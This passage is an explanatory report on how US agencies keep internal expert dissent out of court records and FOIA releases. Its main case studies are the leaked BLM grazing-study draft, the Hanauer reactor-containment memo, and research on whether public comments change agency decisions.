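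Berzon also relied on a 2017 dispute over ending a programme that protected immigrants who had come to the United States as children. The Natural Resources Defense Council (2017), an environmental group, argued in a brief that an agency that leaves out deliberative material "must specifically assert and justify the claim of privilege". Four justices had already written that judicial review "cannot function" if an agency alone decides what the court sees. But the Supreme Court then sent the case back so that the trial judge could settle other questions first. Berzon read that outcome as support for ordering logs, though it seems closer to neutral because the justices did not decide what a record must contain.

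In September 2024, the group that had lost in *Blue Mountains* asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. In its petition, the group called the rule a "one-way ratchet" that undermines judicial review, according to *Petition Urges SCOTUS to Address Whether Agencies May Unilaterally Exclude “Deliberative” Documents* (2024), a notice from its lawyers at Jenner & Block. They argued that under the rule, neither a court nor the challengers could check whether the missing documents were relevant or even supported the agency. The government opposed the petition, and the Court denied it on January 13, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Blue Mountains Biodiversity Project v. Jeffries*. The denial leaves the rule in place in Washington, D.C., and the western states but does not endorse it. In April 2024, Berzon knew of no other federal appeals court that had adopted the rule.

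### Candour against control of the evidence

Agencies argue that exposure would make officials less candid. That is a fair reason to withhold a memo but a weaker reason to withhold a log, which would give the memo's author, date and subject without the advice. Berman points out in *Documents Withheld Under Deliberative Privilege* that a party withholding privileged documents in an ordinary lawsuit has to describe them. Listing 5,000 documents would take a lot of work, but agencies already do similar work in FOIA cases.

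The argument about stated reasons is harder to answer. If a judge should ask only whether the director's explanation holds up, an email showing that the director disliked the biologist is irrelevant. But the biologist's memo is evidence about the springs, whatever the director's motives were. A judge who applies *State Farm* has to compare the explanation with the evidence that was before the agency, and can't do that properly if the agency has removed the evidence against its explanation. Berzon seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

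Courts try to deal with this by separating facts from advice. The D.C. Circuit wrote in 1975 that "purely factual material" is not deliberative and that an agency has no good reason to withhold it. Specialists' memos, however, rarely keep the two separate. In the dusky shark case, the Fisheries Service withheld its own science centre's review of the nearly final impact statement. Oceana objected that the review contained facts, but Judge Cooper accepted an official's sworn statement that the scientific and policy issues were "deeply intertwined" and let the agency withhold it.

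The Ninth Circuit's footnote may not help the biologist much either, because it covers facts the agency relied on. The director relied on the consultant's model, so the agency's lawyers could argue that the footnote doesn't cover the biologist's measurements.

In the courts that follow these rulings, the papers in the mine case would probably sort as follows, from most to least likely to reach the judge:

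1. A data table goes in if the agency printed it in the impact statement or otherwise relied on it. The raw measurements behind the table probably stay out, unless the challengers can show that the decision-makers looked at them.
2. A specialist report goes in if the agency cited it to support a factual claim, and so does a comment letter from another agency. A staff scientist's review of the agency's own draft probably stays out.
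3. A draft chapter stays out unless the agency published it.
4. An email of dissent stays out, normally without an entry in a log. It has a better chance if the challengers already know about it and can show that it contains facts missing from the rest of the record.

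## How did findings deleted by a US land agency help to overturn its grazing rules?

In June 2007 a federal judge in Idaho blocked new grazing rules for about 160 million acres of public land managed by the Bureau of Land Management (BLM). One reason was that the BLM had edited an environmental impact statement to remove its own specialists' predictions of harm. Someone leaked an internal draft containing the predictions, and the draft later appeared in the administrative record.

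The case is *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink*. Western Watersheds Project is a conservation group, and Joe Kraayenbrink was a BLM district manager in Idaho.

### The rules and the specialists

Ranchers need a permit from the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to graze livestock on its land. Rules from 1995 set national criteria for healthy rangeland and required BLM to correct damage from grazing by the start of the next grazing year. They also let any group that asked in writing take part in decisions about a particular allotment, the area a permit covers.

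By July 2002 BLM had a list of changes. Livestock groups and western politicians had asked for the most sweeping ones, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink* (2007). Under these changes, BLM would get two years to decide on a remedy, would need monitoring data first, and would usually have to spread any cut in grazing of more than 10% over five years. Ranchers could own water rights on public land and a share of new fences and wells. BLM would no longer have to consult the wider public when it issued or renewed a permit.

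BLM asked a team of specialists to review the list. In a report dated 29 November 2002, they predicted that limiting public input would cause "greater environmental harm" and recommended broader participation, but BLM kept its changes.

In spring 2003 BLM assembled a second team, which included the wildlife biologist Erick Campbell, the hydrologist William Brookes, a fisheries biologist and a soil scientist. The team finished an internal draft of the impact statement on 17 November 2003. BLM sent the draft to its offices with a request for comments, which the environmental group WildEarth Guardians posted as *BLM Request for Comments on Administrative Review Copy*. In the request, BLM told the offices that the proposed regulations "have been completed". It had therefore finished the proposed rules before its offices reviewed the study of their effects.

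BLM gave its staff until late November to comment, and then a "small team" revised the draft. BLM published the proposed rules on 8 December and the public draft of the impact statement on 2 January 2004. In court it produced a sworn statement from the team's leader, Borchard, but by 2006 it still had not identified the other members. Brookes told a reporter that they were "range cons", or range conservationists.

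The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink* (2011) gives a different chronology, with the first team reporting in July 2002 and the second team starting work after the public commented on the December 2003 proposal. That can't be right, since the same passage dates the second team's report to November 2003. The opinion also attributes the deletions to the team that prepared the final statement. The district court cited the documents page by page, and its dates fit BLM's request for comments. The difference matters because, on the district court's dates, the criticism had already been deleted when the public first saw a draft.

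### What the small team removed

In 2005, High Country News' *New grazing rules ride on doctored science* compared the internal draft with the final statement, and the court rulings quote more of both.

| Subject | Internal draft, November 2003 | Published statements, 2004 and 2005 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife | "a slow long-term adverse effect on wildlife and biological diversity in general" | Short-term harm at most, in a few cases; some wildlife might benefit |
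| Streamside land | Continued decline | No change, or a slight improvement |
| Private ownership of water rights, fences and wells | Much weaker BLM control over grazing and long-term harm to wildlife | Little or no impact |
| Monitoring | Too little money and staff for "even minimal monitoring" | No such warning |
| Less public consultation | Long-term harm to wildlife and to species at risk | No environmental harm; quicker decisions would help vegetation |

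BLM didn't deny rewriting the analysis. Bud Cribley, its manager for rangeland resources, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Land Study on Grazing Denounced* that the draft "needed a lot of work" and that BLM had based its changes on good science. A BLM statement dismissed Campbell and Brookes's work as "personal opinion and unsubstantiated assertions". Campbell replied that the deleted science came from peer-reviewed journals, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Grazing Regulations Include Doctored Environmental Analysis*. The judge also noted the draft's "heavy citation" of scientific studies, which makes BLM's description hard to accept. The court blocked the rules within weeks, so nobody knows whether the specialists were right about the wildlife.

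### How the opponents got the draft

BLM had posted the internal draft on a password-protected website, but a coalition of environmental groups obtained the draft's two central chapters, on the existing environment and on the effects of the rules. The coalition included them in its comments of 1 March 2004, one day before the deadline (Feller, 2004, *Ride 'Em Cowboy*). Feller, a law professor, helped write those comments and later represented one of the groups on appeal.

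The deleted findings were leaked. Feller (2004) wrote in *Grazing Decision Cover-Up* that an analysis by BLM's experts was "later leaked to me and others", but didn't name the source. Feller was hardly neutral, but the passages quoted in the article match those the courts later quoted.

Campbell and Brookes spoke to the Los Angeles Times in June 2005, after both had left BLM and more than a year after the coalition had used the draft. "They took all of our science and reversed it 180 degrees," Campbell said. Brookes said that officials in Washington had called in a new team because the document didn't support the rules. The interviews showed how two of the overruled specialists understood what had happened to their work, which readers couldn't learn from the leaked chapters.

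### Objections from outside BLM and a late reply

The Fish and Wildlife Service, which protects endangered species, reached much the same view as BLM's specialists. In 17 pages of comments, it warned that the changes "could have profound impacts on wildlife resources". It worried about the loss of public input and delays in arid country, where many plants and animals are already near the limits of what they can tolerate. The EPA objected more narrowly, to the extra year BLM would have to correct damage.

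The Service sent its comments in June 2004, three months after the comment period closed, according to High Country News. BLM later pointed out in court that the comments were unsigned and marked "Draft". The judge gave this little weight because they had come from the Service's head office and BLM had met Service officials in October 2005 to discuss them.

BLM published the final impact statement in June 2005 without mentioning the deletions. It first explained them in an addendum dated 31 March 2006, which it wrote mainly to answer the Service. The explanation began on page 50, in reply to a commenter who had complained about the editing of the internal draft. Without the leak, BLM might never have explained the deletions.

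BLM wrote that it had corrected misreadings of the proposed rules and misstatements of law. It responded to the shortage of money and staff for monitoring only by saying that it settled such matters in its annual budget and planned to keep data collection a priority. It didn't address the prediction of long-term harm to wildlife. BLM took no public comments on the addendum and issued the final rules on 12 July 2006.

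### The injunction of September 2006

On 11 August 2006, the day the rules were due to take effect, Judge Lynn Winmill blocked their limits on public participation. Western Watersheds Project then asked for an order blocking the changes to the rangeland health criteria and to ownership. To get that order before trial, it had to show that it would probably win and that waiting might cause irreparable harm.

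The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho granted the order on 25 September 2006 in *Western Watersheds Project v. Kraayenbrink*. Winmill accepted that BLM had "broad discretion to resolve conflicts among its own experts", as the Supreme Court had held in the Oregon dam case. But in that case the Army Corps had explained why it disagreed with the state's scientists. BLM had told the court nothing about the qualifications of the people who rejected the draft, so Winmill had "no basis to conclude" that BLM had chosen reasonably between experts.

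BLM had also completed the rules before staff reviewed the draft, and then rejected the draft's main conclusions within weeks. Winmill thought this timing raised serious questions about whether BLM had taken the "hard look" that NEPA requires.

Most importantly, the criticism came from BLM's own experts and, in Winmill's words, "strikes at [the] heart" of the new rules. BLM therefore had to discuss it in the impact statement, while the public could still comment on its response. An explanation in March 2006 came too late. Under this reasoning, the public is entitled to learn that experts disagreed and to have a chance to test the agency's reasons for overruling them.

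Winmill also used the deleted findings to decide whether the rules threatened irreparable harm. BLM argued that no such harm could occur until it applied the rules to particular pieces of land. Winmill answered that the specialists had warned about the cumulative effect of many small decisions, and that BLM was about to assess more than a million acres in Idaho.

### The 2007 judgment and the appeal

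The order of September 2006 was preliminary, and BLM had not yet had time to file its full administrative record. By 8 June 2007, Winmill had read that record and blocked the rules entirely. He wrote that an agency may choose between its experts but must describe in the impact statement the conflict and how it was resolved. BLM had identified only "minor inaccuracies" in the internal draft and had never refuted the draft's main criticisms.

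Winmill also checked BLM's reassurance that the delays would affect few allotments. BLM had evaluated 7,437 high-priority allotments and found that grazing had caused violations on only 16% of them. By Winmill's estimate, BLM lacked current monitoring data for at least half of these allotments. It was proposing to require such data before it could blame cattle for damage, yet it had cleared cattle on many allotments without that data. The problem also looked much larger when measured in acres. According to BLM's own figures for 2002, grazing was a significant cause of violations on more than 23 million acres.

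The judgment had other grounds besides the deleted findings. BLM had failed to explain why it needed to limit public input, and it had broken the Endangered Species Act by not formally consulting the Fish and Wildlife Service. The record on consultation contained more dissent from inside BLM. Campbell had written that "we are definitely in a 'may affect' situation", which is the legal trigger for consultation, and the head of BLM's fish and wildlife programme had called consultation a "no brainer". Winmill might well have blocked the rules over the lack of consultation even if nobody had leaked the draft.

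BLM and two groups that represented ranchers appealed, but BLM dropped its appeal in December 2008. It then supported the conservationists' argument that the ranchers' groups had no right to continue alone. The Ninth Circuit let the groups continue because the judgment had concretely harmed individual ranchers. One, for example, couldn't get title to a water pipeline and troughs.

On 1 September 2010 the appeals court ruled against the ranchers' groups on the main points. It upheld the findings that BLM had violated NEPA and the Endangered Species Act, along with the permanent ban on the rules. It sent back a third claim, under the statute that governs public land, because Winmill had not given enough deference to BLM's reading of that statute. An amended opinion in January 2011 changed a few citations but not the outcome.

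### How the case met the four conditions

Outsiders can use an overruled analysis only if someone writes it down, it reaches them in time, and a court or other forum gives it weight. Specialists at the Bureau of Land Management wrote theirs down because the National Environmental Policy Act required an impact statement and the bureau had asked them to draft it. They wrote in detail and cited sources, so a judge could see that their analysis was more than a complaint.

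The coalition got the chapters only because someone was willing to break the rules and leak them. No law entitled the coalition to them in early 2004, and BLM could probably have resisted a FOIA request by claiming the deliberative process privilege. If the leak had come a few days later, the coalition would have missed the deadline for using the chapters in its comments, though it could still have used them in court and the press.

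The courts could overturn the rules only because Congress had passed laws against what BLM did. The leak, the published objections and the newspaper interviews all came before July 2006, and BLM adopted the rules anyway.

### Would a judge see the draft today?

*Blue Mountains* now binds federal courts in Idaho. Under that ruling, BLM's lawyers could call the internal draft deliberative and leave it out of the record, and they normally would not have to list it. In 2007 Winmill cited the draft by page number and mentioned no dispute over whether it belonged in the record.

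The two leaked chapters would still have a fair chance of being considered in court. The coalition had submitted them as comments, and an agency can't easily claim that it never considered the comments it received. BLM might argue that the leak didn't waive its privilege, but a judge would have trouble ignoring chapters that the agency's own scientists wrote.

The rest of the internal evidence would probably stay out of the record. Feller described a leak of only two chapters, so the challengers might not have known to ask for the 2002 report or the staff's remarks about endangered species. They might get around this problem through the Endangered Species Act, because Winmill held that claims under that Act need not rest on the administrative record alone. He accepted sworn statements from outside experts, including a fisheries biologist who had worked for BLM for 19 years.

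An agency can also avoid creating such a draft. Bloomberg Government's *Grazing Proposal Skips Review, Shifts Water Oversight* (2026) reported that in May 2026 BLM proposed another overhaul of its grazing rules, covering 155 million acres, and chose not to prepare an impact statement. BLM relied on a categorical exclusion, which exempts a type of action from detailed environmental study. It argues that the changes are administrative and procedural, and that it can study the effects of individual permits later. This is hard to reconcile with its past practice. Western Watersheds Project's *Comments on Revision of Regulations for Grazing Administration, Exclusive of Alaska* (2026) points out that BLM prepared impact statements for the 1995 and 2006 rules and announced one for a planned revision in 2020.

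It was unclear in early November 2026 whether the new rules were final. On 7 November, RFD-TV's *Public Lands Grazing Rules Face First Major Rewrite Since 1995* (2026) referred to final regulations, but three days later Western Watersheds Project's *Forest Service's Proposed Regulations Entrench Livestock Industry on Public Lands* (2026) still called them "newly proposed". BLM did not prepare an impact statement, so it had no need for a team of biologists and hydrologists to write one. In its comments on the proposal, Western Watersheds Project instead quoted the prediction about wildlife that BLM's specialists had made in 2003.

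## What can a Freedom of Information Act request obtain, and what can be withheld?

The opponents of the grazing rules got the specialists' draft through a leak. A FOIA request is the lawful way to ask for such a paper, and the requester need not give a reason. Requests work best for getting facts and old documents, and for finding out that a document exists. The government may withhold recent internal advice, and requests are often too slow for anyone with a deadline.

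### From the letter to the redacted page

A request must describe the records well enough for the agency's staff to find them. *Freedom of Information Act Request* (Weiss, 1979) is a good example. Weiss wrote to the NRC on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists to request the rest of the "Nugget File", papers on reactor safety that Stephen Hanauer, an NRC engineer, had collected over many years. Weiss named the file, gave a cut-off date and attached a list of the papers the Union already had. Weiss also asked the NRC to waive its fees and offered to pay up to $50 if it refused.

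The law then gave agencies ten working days to answer. Felton (1979), who ran the NRC's records division, released the papers after about 40.

The NRC had given the Union the earlier part of the file in 1976. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) later told another requester that the file had about 1,800 pages and that nearly everything in the 1976 release had been public long before. The release still gave the Union Hanauer's selection of the incidents that mattered for safety. Pollard (1979) edited 95 pages of excerpts for the Union as *The Nugget file*.

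Requesting a document is harder when the requester doesn't know whether it exists. In the mine example, a request for "all records about the mine" could cover thousands of emails and take months. A request for memos from staff biologists to the director about the springs would go faster, but the requester has to guess that somebody wrote one. The agency has to make a reasonable search, but it doesn't have to answer questions or create new records.

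Agency staff black out whatever an exemption covers. FOIA requires them to release any "reasonably segregable portion" of a record, so one paragraph of exempt advice doesn't normally justify withholding the measurements on the next page. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), agencies decided what to release in about half of the requests they closed in fiscal year 2025. They released everything in 19% of those requests, part of the material in 75% and nothing in 6%. In most of the other half, they found no records.

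These figures are a poor guide to how a request for the biologist's memo would fare. The Department of Homeland Security received 60% of all requests, many of them from people who wanted immigration files. Two privacy exemptions made up 61% of the exemptions agencies cited, while Exemption 5, which covers internal advice, made up 6%.

### Waiting for an answer

A request counts as backlogged once it has waited longer than the legal limit, which is now normally 20 working days.

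| Fiscal year | 2015 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests received | 713,168 | 1,501,432 | 1,707,197 |
| Backlog at the end of the year | 102,828 | 267,056 | 339,671 |
| Average time for a simple request (days) | 23 | 44 | 49 |
| Full-time FOIA staff | 4,122 | 5,628 | 4,823 |

In 2025, agencies received 14% more requests than the year before, while the number of staff fell by 14%. Processing times varied widely. Fifty-eight agencies, including the Justice and State departments, handled simple requests in 20 days or less on average. Complex requests involve many documents or several offices, and a quarter of those that agencies completed took more than 100 days.

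Suppose the agency in the mine example publishes a draft impact statement and allows 45 days for comments. At the average processing speed, a group that files a simple request on the first day will get its answer after the comment period closes. If the agency denies the request, an appeal takes another 94 days on average. The group can ask for a longer comment period, but the agency doesn't have to grant it.

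Records that arrive late may still be useful to a newspaper. But a court may not fault the agency for ignoring evidence that nobody raised in time, as Oceana found with the 2009 study of video cameras.

FOIA has a fast track, mainly for cases where delay could endanger someone's life or safety, and for journalists and others who urgently need to inform the public about government activity. A threat to a rare fish would not meet the safety test, so the group would have to show that it urgently needed to inform the public.

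### Appeal, lawsuit and the Vaughn index

A requester normally has to appeal within the agency before suing, but can sue at once if the agency misses its deadline. The agency does not lose the case just because it missed the deadline, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Considerations Part 2*, but the lawsuit puts a judge in charge of the timetable.

Judges decide nearly all FOIA cases on written submissions, without a trial. The agency bears the burden of proof, but it has a large advantage because it has read the documents and the requester hasn't. It describes them in a sworn declaration, which judges presume is honest. "Purely speculative" doubts from the requester won't overcome that presumption.

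The Vaughn index reduces this advantage. It is named after *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit recognised that requesters can hardly dispute an exemption without a description of what the agency is withholding. An entry for the biologist's memo might read: "Memo, four pages, staff biologist to director, effect of pumping on springs, withheld in full under Exemption 5." The group could then ask what the memo concluded, or take the matter to a journalist or a member of Congress.

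Courts sometimes reject an index because it is too vague to be useful. In 2009, a federal appeals court overturned part of a ruling in favor of the US Patent and Trademark Office because the agency's index gave too little factual basis for using Exemption 5.

### What Exemption 5 protects

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that an opponent in a lawsuit could not ordinarily obtain. It therefore brings several courtroom privileges into FOIA, including the deliberative process privilege. To use that privilege, an agency must show that a document meets two tests:

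- It is predecisional, which means that someone wrote it before the agency made its final decision on the matter.
- It is deliberative, which means that someone prepared it to help the agency form its position.

A memo that explains a decision the agency has already made fails the first test, and a table of water levels in the springs will usually fail the second because it records facts, not opinions. The biologist's advice to reject the mine passes both tests because it is a recommendation made before the decision.

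An agency can withhold even facts when they are bound up with judgement. In *Montrose Chemical v. Train* (1974), the D.C. Circuit let the EPA withhold staff summaries of the evidence presented at a public hearing on the pesticide DDT. All the evidence was public, but the staff had used judgement in choosing what to tell the EPA's administrator. An agency could make a similar argument for withholding a biologist's selection of data.

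The privilege is especially likely to keep rejected advice from the public. Under *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), a memo loses its protection if the agency expressly adopts it as the reason for a final decision. So if the director adopts the consultant's report, the public can probably read it, but the biologist's memo stays privileged because the director did not follow it.

Congress narrowed the privilege in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016. An agency may now withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids release. For deliberative documents, that interest is mainly candid advice. In 2021 the D.C. Circuit held that the agency must explain how releasing the kind of document at issue would impede the kind of deliberation at issue, and that a general warning about a chilling effect is not enough.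 The change helps requesters, since an agency could previously win just by showing that the document met the two tests.

The FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 ended the deliberative process privilege for records that are at least 25 years old when someone requests them. This helps historians much more than people who want to stop a current project, such as a mine.

### Drafts that "died on the vine"

The Supreme Court most recently applied the two tests in *US Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), a dispute over records about the EPA's rule on cooling-water intakes. The two wildlife agencies gave the Sierra Club thousands of records but withheld the drafts in which their staff had concluded that the rule was likely to jeopardize protected species. The Ninth Circuit ordered the agencies to release several of these drafts because it found that they contained the agencies' final view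 of the November 2013 version of the rule.

The Supreme Court disagreed by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that whether a document is final depends on whether the agency treats it as its settled position. A document isn't final just because nothing follows it, since a proposal sometimes "dies on the vine". The staff had labelled these papers as drafts, their superiors had not approved them, and nobody had sent them to the EPA. The majority called them "drafts of draft biological opinions" because the procedure allowed changes even after a draft reached the EPA.

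The Sierra Club argued that the findings were final in practice because they made the EPA change its rule. According to the Department of Justice's *The Supreme Court's Exemption 5 Ruling*, the majority answered that only legal consequences determine whether a document is final. An unapproved draft may persuade another agency, but it doesn't legally bind that agency.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed that a draft of a draft is normally exempt. But he thought a completed draft opinion is effectively final, because after a draft finding of jeopardy the EPA has only four ways to proceed and is in almost the same legal position as after a final opinion. He would have presumed that such drafts are public. He couldn't tell from the evidence whether the disputed papers had reached that stage, so he wanted the lower court to find out.

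The majority seems right that these drafts did not yet speak for the agencies. But its rule gives managers a good deal of control, because they can keep a finding of jeopardy private by declining to approve it. The majority did say that the privilege would not cover a decision that was final in practice but disguised as a draft, though someone who can't read the draft would find this difficult to prove.

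The specialists arguably prevailed here, since the EPA changed its rule. But the privilege applies whether managers set a warning aside because it has already led to a change or because it is inconvenient.

The Sierra Club made its requests before the 2016 law, so the Court did not apply the foreseeable-harm standard. A requester today could ask what harm would come from releasing the drafts after so many years. Otherwise the privilege on drafts from December 2013 will last until December 2038.

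### The Hanauer memo

Stephen Hanauer, who kept the Nugget File, also gave one of the best-known internal warnings about American reactors. He gave it in September 1972, when he was on the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors until the NRC replaced it in 1975.

The subject was the containment, the structure meant to hold in steam and radioactive material after an accident. In a pressure-suppression design, the steam passes through a pool of water or over ice and condenses, so the containment can be smaller and rated for a lower pressure. A "dry" containment is large and strong enough to take the full pressure by itself.

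Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, concluded that the safety disadvantages of these designs outweighed the advantages. If steam got past the water or ice without condensing, it could overload the containment. Nobody tested the strength or leak-tightness of the barrier meant to prevent this. Valves in the barrier could also stick open. Five had recently been found partly open at the Quad Cities 2 reactor in Illinois, and the extra position indicators that engineers had just fitted to them failed to show the problem.

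Hanauer also worried that hydrogen would reach dangerous concentrations sooner in a smaller space. The staff had recently concluded that both it and General Electric (GE) had been misreading GE's ten-year-old test results. Hanauer recommended that the Commission discourage such containments and, perhaps two years after adopting the policy, stop accepting them in new construction permit applications.

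Joseph Hendrie, a colleague on the regulatory staff, replied five days later in a note to John O'Leary, who had also received Hanauer's memo (Hendrie, 1972). He found the idea "attractive" in some ways and praised the "brute simplicity" of dry containments. But he wrote that everyone in the nuclear field had accepted pressure suppression, and that reversing the policy "could well be the end of nuclear power". He said it would cast doubt on plants that already had licences, might make others impossible to license, and would create "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about". He did not dispute any of Hanauer's technical points.

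The quotations from Hendrie's note come from a copy on a private website, but an official list supports them. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1986) answered a FOIA request about containments, it listed a paper with the same date as the note and almost the same sentence about "conventional wisdom".

It is unclear when the public first saw the two papers. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that it had obtained them through FOIA and released them in October 1972. That would have been very quick, because someone outside the Commission would have had to learn of the papers, request them and receive them within about five weeks. In official documents, the public argument dates from 1978, when Hendrie was chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That July, the NRC's *Technical update on pressure suppression type containments* described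 the concerns as having "recently" become a subject of discussion in Congress and among the public. The Union may have remembered the wrong year, but October 1978 doesn't fit as the first release either, because Senator Gary Hart was already writing to Hendrie about the papers by early September. The claim that the papers were obtained through FOIA therefore rests on the Union's own account.

Senator Robert Stafford asked for a hearing on the two papers, and Hart's subcommittee planned one for 26 September 1978. In a letter to Hart, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1980) placed in its public reading room, Hendrie said the hearing was cancelled after an "unhappy encounter" left him with a broken jaw. Scheduling problems and then the Three Mile Island accident caused more delay, and Stafford finally questioned both men in February 1980. In the same letter, Hendrie defended other staff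 papers from 1972 to 1974 that the Union had criticised, writing that they were "often cryptic" and left out background that the original readers already knew. This is a reasonable caution about any internal note released years later, but Hendrie's remark about the end of nuclear power is fairly clear.

The NRC's 1978 report answered Hanauer's seven concerns one by one and concluded that none was still an unresolved safety issue. Hanauer had also changed his mind by June 1978, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1989) noted when it rejected a petition based partly on the memo. Hendrie was by then running the agency where Hanauer worked, but that doesn't show that Hanauer changed his mind under pressure.

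Anna Harlowe of the Ecology Center of Southern California filed the petition in March 1989, asking the NRC to fix or close every GE reactor. The NRC replied that she had told its staff nothing new, but it conceded that if the core melted, the chance of some kind of failure in the Mark I, GE's oldest containment type, might be anywhere from 10 to 90%. It judged the risk acceptable because it expected a melted core to be very rare. A draft study of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had estimated serious core damage about once in 120,000 years of reactor operation.

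Harlowe also cited the Reed Report, a critical study of GE's reactors that GE's own staff wrote in 1975. GE had always treated it as proprietary, and FOIA's Exemption 4 can allow an agency to withhold such documents.

The 1972 papers returned to the news in March 2011, when Mark I containments at Fukushima leaked radioactive material. The Union counted 23 American reactors of the same type. The accident supports a general distrust of small containments, but it doesn't confirm all of Hanauer's reasoning. Hanauer mainly questioned whether the design could cope with the pipe break it was built for, whereas the cores at Fukushima melted after the plant lost power. Hanauer had also feared a hydrogen explosion inside the containment, but at Fukushima the hydrogen exploded in the surrounding buildings.

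### Redactions for security

Agencies can also withhold a safety finding because it might help an attacker. In July 2011, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed an analysis of what would happen to nuclear plants if upstream dams failed. The NRC released it in March 2012 with passages blacked out as security-sensitive. That September, Richard Perkins, the lead author, complained to the NRC's inspector general that the agency was using security as a pretext to hide embarrassing information. The Huffington Post obtained an uncensored copy the following month.

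A saboteur could learn from the analysis which dam to attack, which is a reason to withhold it. But a dam can also fail by accident, and people who live near the plant have good reason to want to know about that risk. A requester who shares Perkins's suspicion will have trouble in court, because judges often defer to an agency's prediction that disclosure would cause harm, especially on national security.

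## Does disclosure change decisions, and does it change what analysts write down?

The leaked draft of the grazing study helped overturn the grazing rules. Hanauer's memo on reactor containments also became public, but the NRC didn't abandon the design. Broader studies suggest that outside comments often change a project's details but less often change which plan the agency picks. They also suggest that officials produce a lot of extra paperwork in response to the threat of a lawsuit. Whether the same threat keeps frank warnings off paper is much less certain.

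### Taylor's theory

An agency that exists to build dams has little reason to listen to its own biologists, and NEPA doesn't require it to follow their advice. Serge Taylor argued in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) that such analysts gain influence anyway, because outsiders can read their work and sue. A director who ignores a biologist's warning risks losing the project in court, which gives the biologist bargaining power.

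The theory depends on a chain of events, and researchers can test each of them:

1. The agency has to produce an analysis, so it needs specialists.
2. Outsiders read the analysis and notice what the agency played down or avoided.
3. They can credibly threaten to sue, because judges take expert criticism seriously.
4. Managers see the threat coming and give the specialists more say.
5. Projects change, often before anyone goes to court.

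Lawsuit statistics alone can't show whether Taylor was right. If managers fix weak projects in advance, opponents will bring few lawsuits and agencies will win most of them. But the numbers would look much the same if lawsuits were so ineffective that managers could ignore them.

The specialists' influence also depends on their position in the agency. Shapiro (2017), in *Structure and Process*, interviewed 16 people who worked on environmental assessments and 16 who worked on cost-benefit analyses, and found that analysts with more independence were better able to challenge the decision their agency preferred. The threat of a lawsuit may therefore do little to help a biologist who answers directly to the manager promoting the mine.

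### Do judges listen to expert agencies?

Blumm and Brown (1990), in *Pluralism and the Environment*, compared environmental agencies' comments on projects with the results of NEPA lawsuits. Courts were much more likely to find a violation when those agencies had raised serious concerns, and usually found compliance when the agencies had approved of the project. There were exceptions, but they concluded that the comments had "a profound effect" on the outcome. Blumm and Nelson (2013), in *Pluralism and the Environment Revisited*, found that comments from federal and state agencies were still a good predictor of the outcome, though not the only influence on it.

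EPA complaints about an impact statement could predict a loss in court without causing it. A badly researched statement will tend both to attract complaints and to lose in court, and it might lose even if the EPA stayed silent. Environmental groups may also prefer to sue when an expert agency is already on their side.

Politics could also produce part of the pattern, because an administration that pushes weak projects through could provoke both the critical letters and the defeats. *Presidential Politics and Judicial Review* (Adelman and Glicksman, 2017) found that plaintiffs were 2.7 times as likely to win NEPA cases in the district courts under George W. Bush as under Barack Obama. Under Bush, they won 48% of cases before Democratic appointees and 31% before Republican appointees. Under Obama, they won 24% and 14%, respectively.

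Still, the letters themselves probably help the plaintiffs. Courts expect an agency to answer other agencies' objections, so a critical letter gives the plaintiffs a legal argument as well as a scientific one. A commenting agency can also get new evidence collected, as the EPA did with the second Westway fish survey.

Blumm and Brown advised members of the public to encourage comments from expert agencies that share their views. This is sensible on either reading, since a critical letter at least helps them identify cases worth bringing. The advice is less useful to the lead agency's own biologist, who benefits only if another agency reaches the same conclusion, as the Fish and Wildlife Service did about grazing.

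### How often comments change a project

The most direct evidence on decisions comes from *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025), which examined 108 impact statements spanning 22 years and reported that public comments led to substantive changes in 62% of them. The study looked for changes to the alternatives (the versions of the project that the agency compares), the measures for reducing harm, and the agency's preferred alternative.

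| What the agency changed | Statements with the change | Agency credited public comments | Credited changes as a share of all statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The alternatives | 78 of 108 | 69 | 64% |
| Measures to reduce harm | 45 of 108 | 45 | 42% |
| The preferred alternative | 21 of 104 | 21 | 20% |

These figures are not quite consistent. The total of 62% is lower than the 64% for changes to the alternatives alone, which should all count towards the total. The study's abstract also says that comments led to a new preferred alternative in 11% of cases, but 21 out of 104 is 20%. The abstract's statement that agencies credited the public 88% of the time refers only to the 78 statements in which they changed the alternatives. Based on the raw counts, agencies appear to have credited comments with some change in at least 64% of statements.

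A bigger problem is that the study relies on the agencies' own explanations. An agency has good reasons to credit the public, since this makes its review look responsive and a judge may later read that review. The agency might have made some of the changes anyway because of costs or new data. The perfect scores for two of the three types of change add to this concern.

A substantive change also isn't necessarily a safer one, because mining companies and ranchers comment too, and a change that pleases them may be worse for the springs. Even so, comments probably had some effect across so many projects. The results partly support Taylor's theory. Outsiders who can read an analysis often get something changed, but the agency usually keeps its preferred plan. The results also come from years when agencies routinely published drafts for comment, which Interior no longer requires its bureaus to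 do.

### How real is the threat of a lawsuit?

Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, estimated that opponents challenge only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. Official counts show 1,499 lawsuits between 2001 and 2013, or about 115 a year. Nobody counts the decisions, so they estimated roughly 51,000 a year by scaling up from the number of impact statements.

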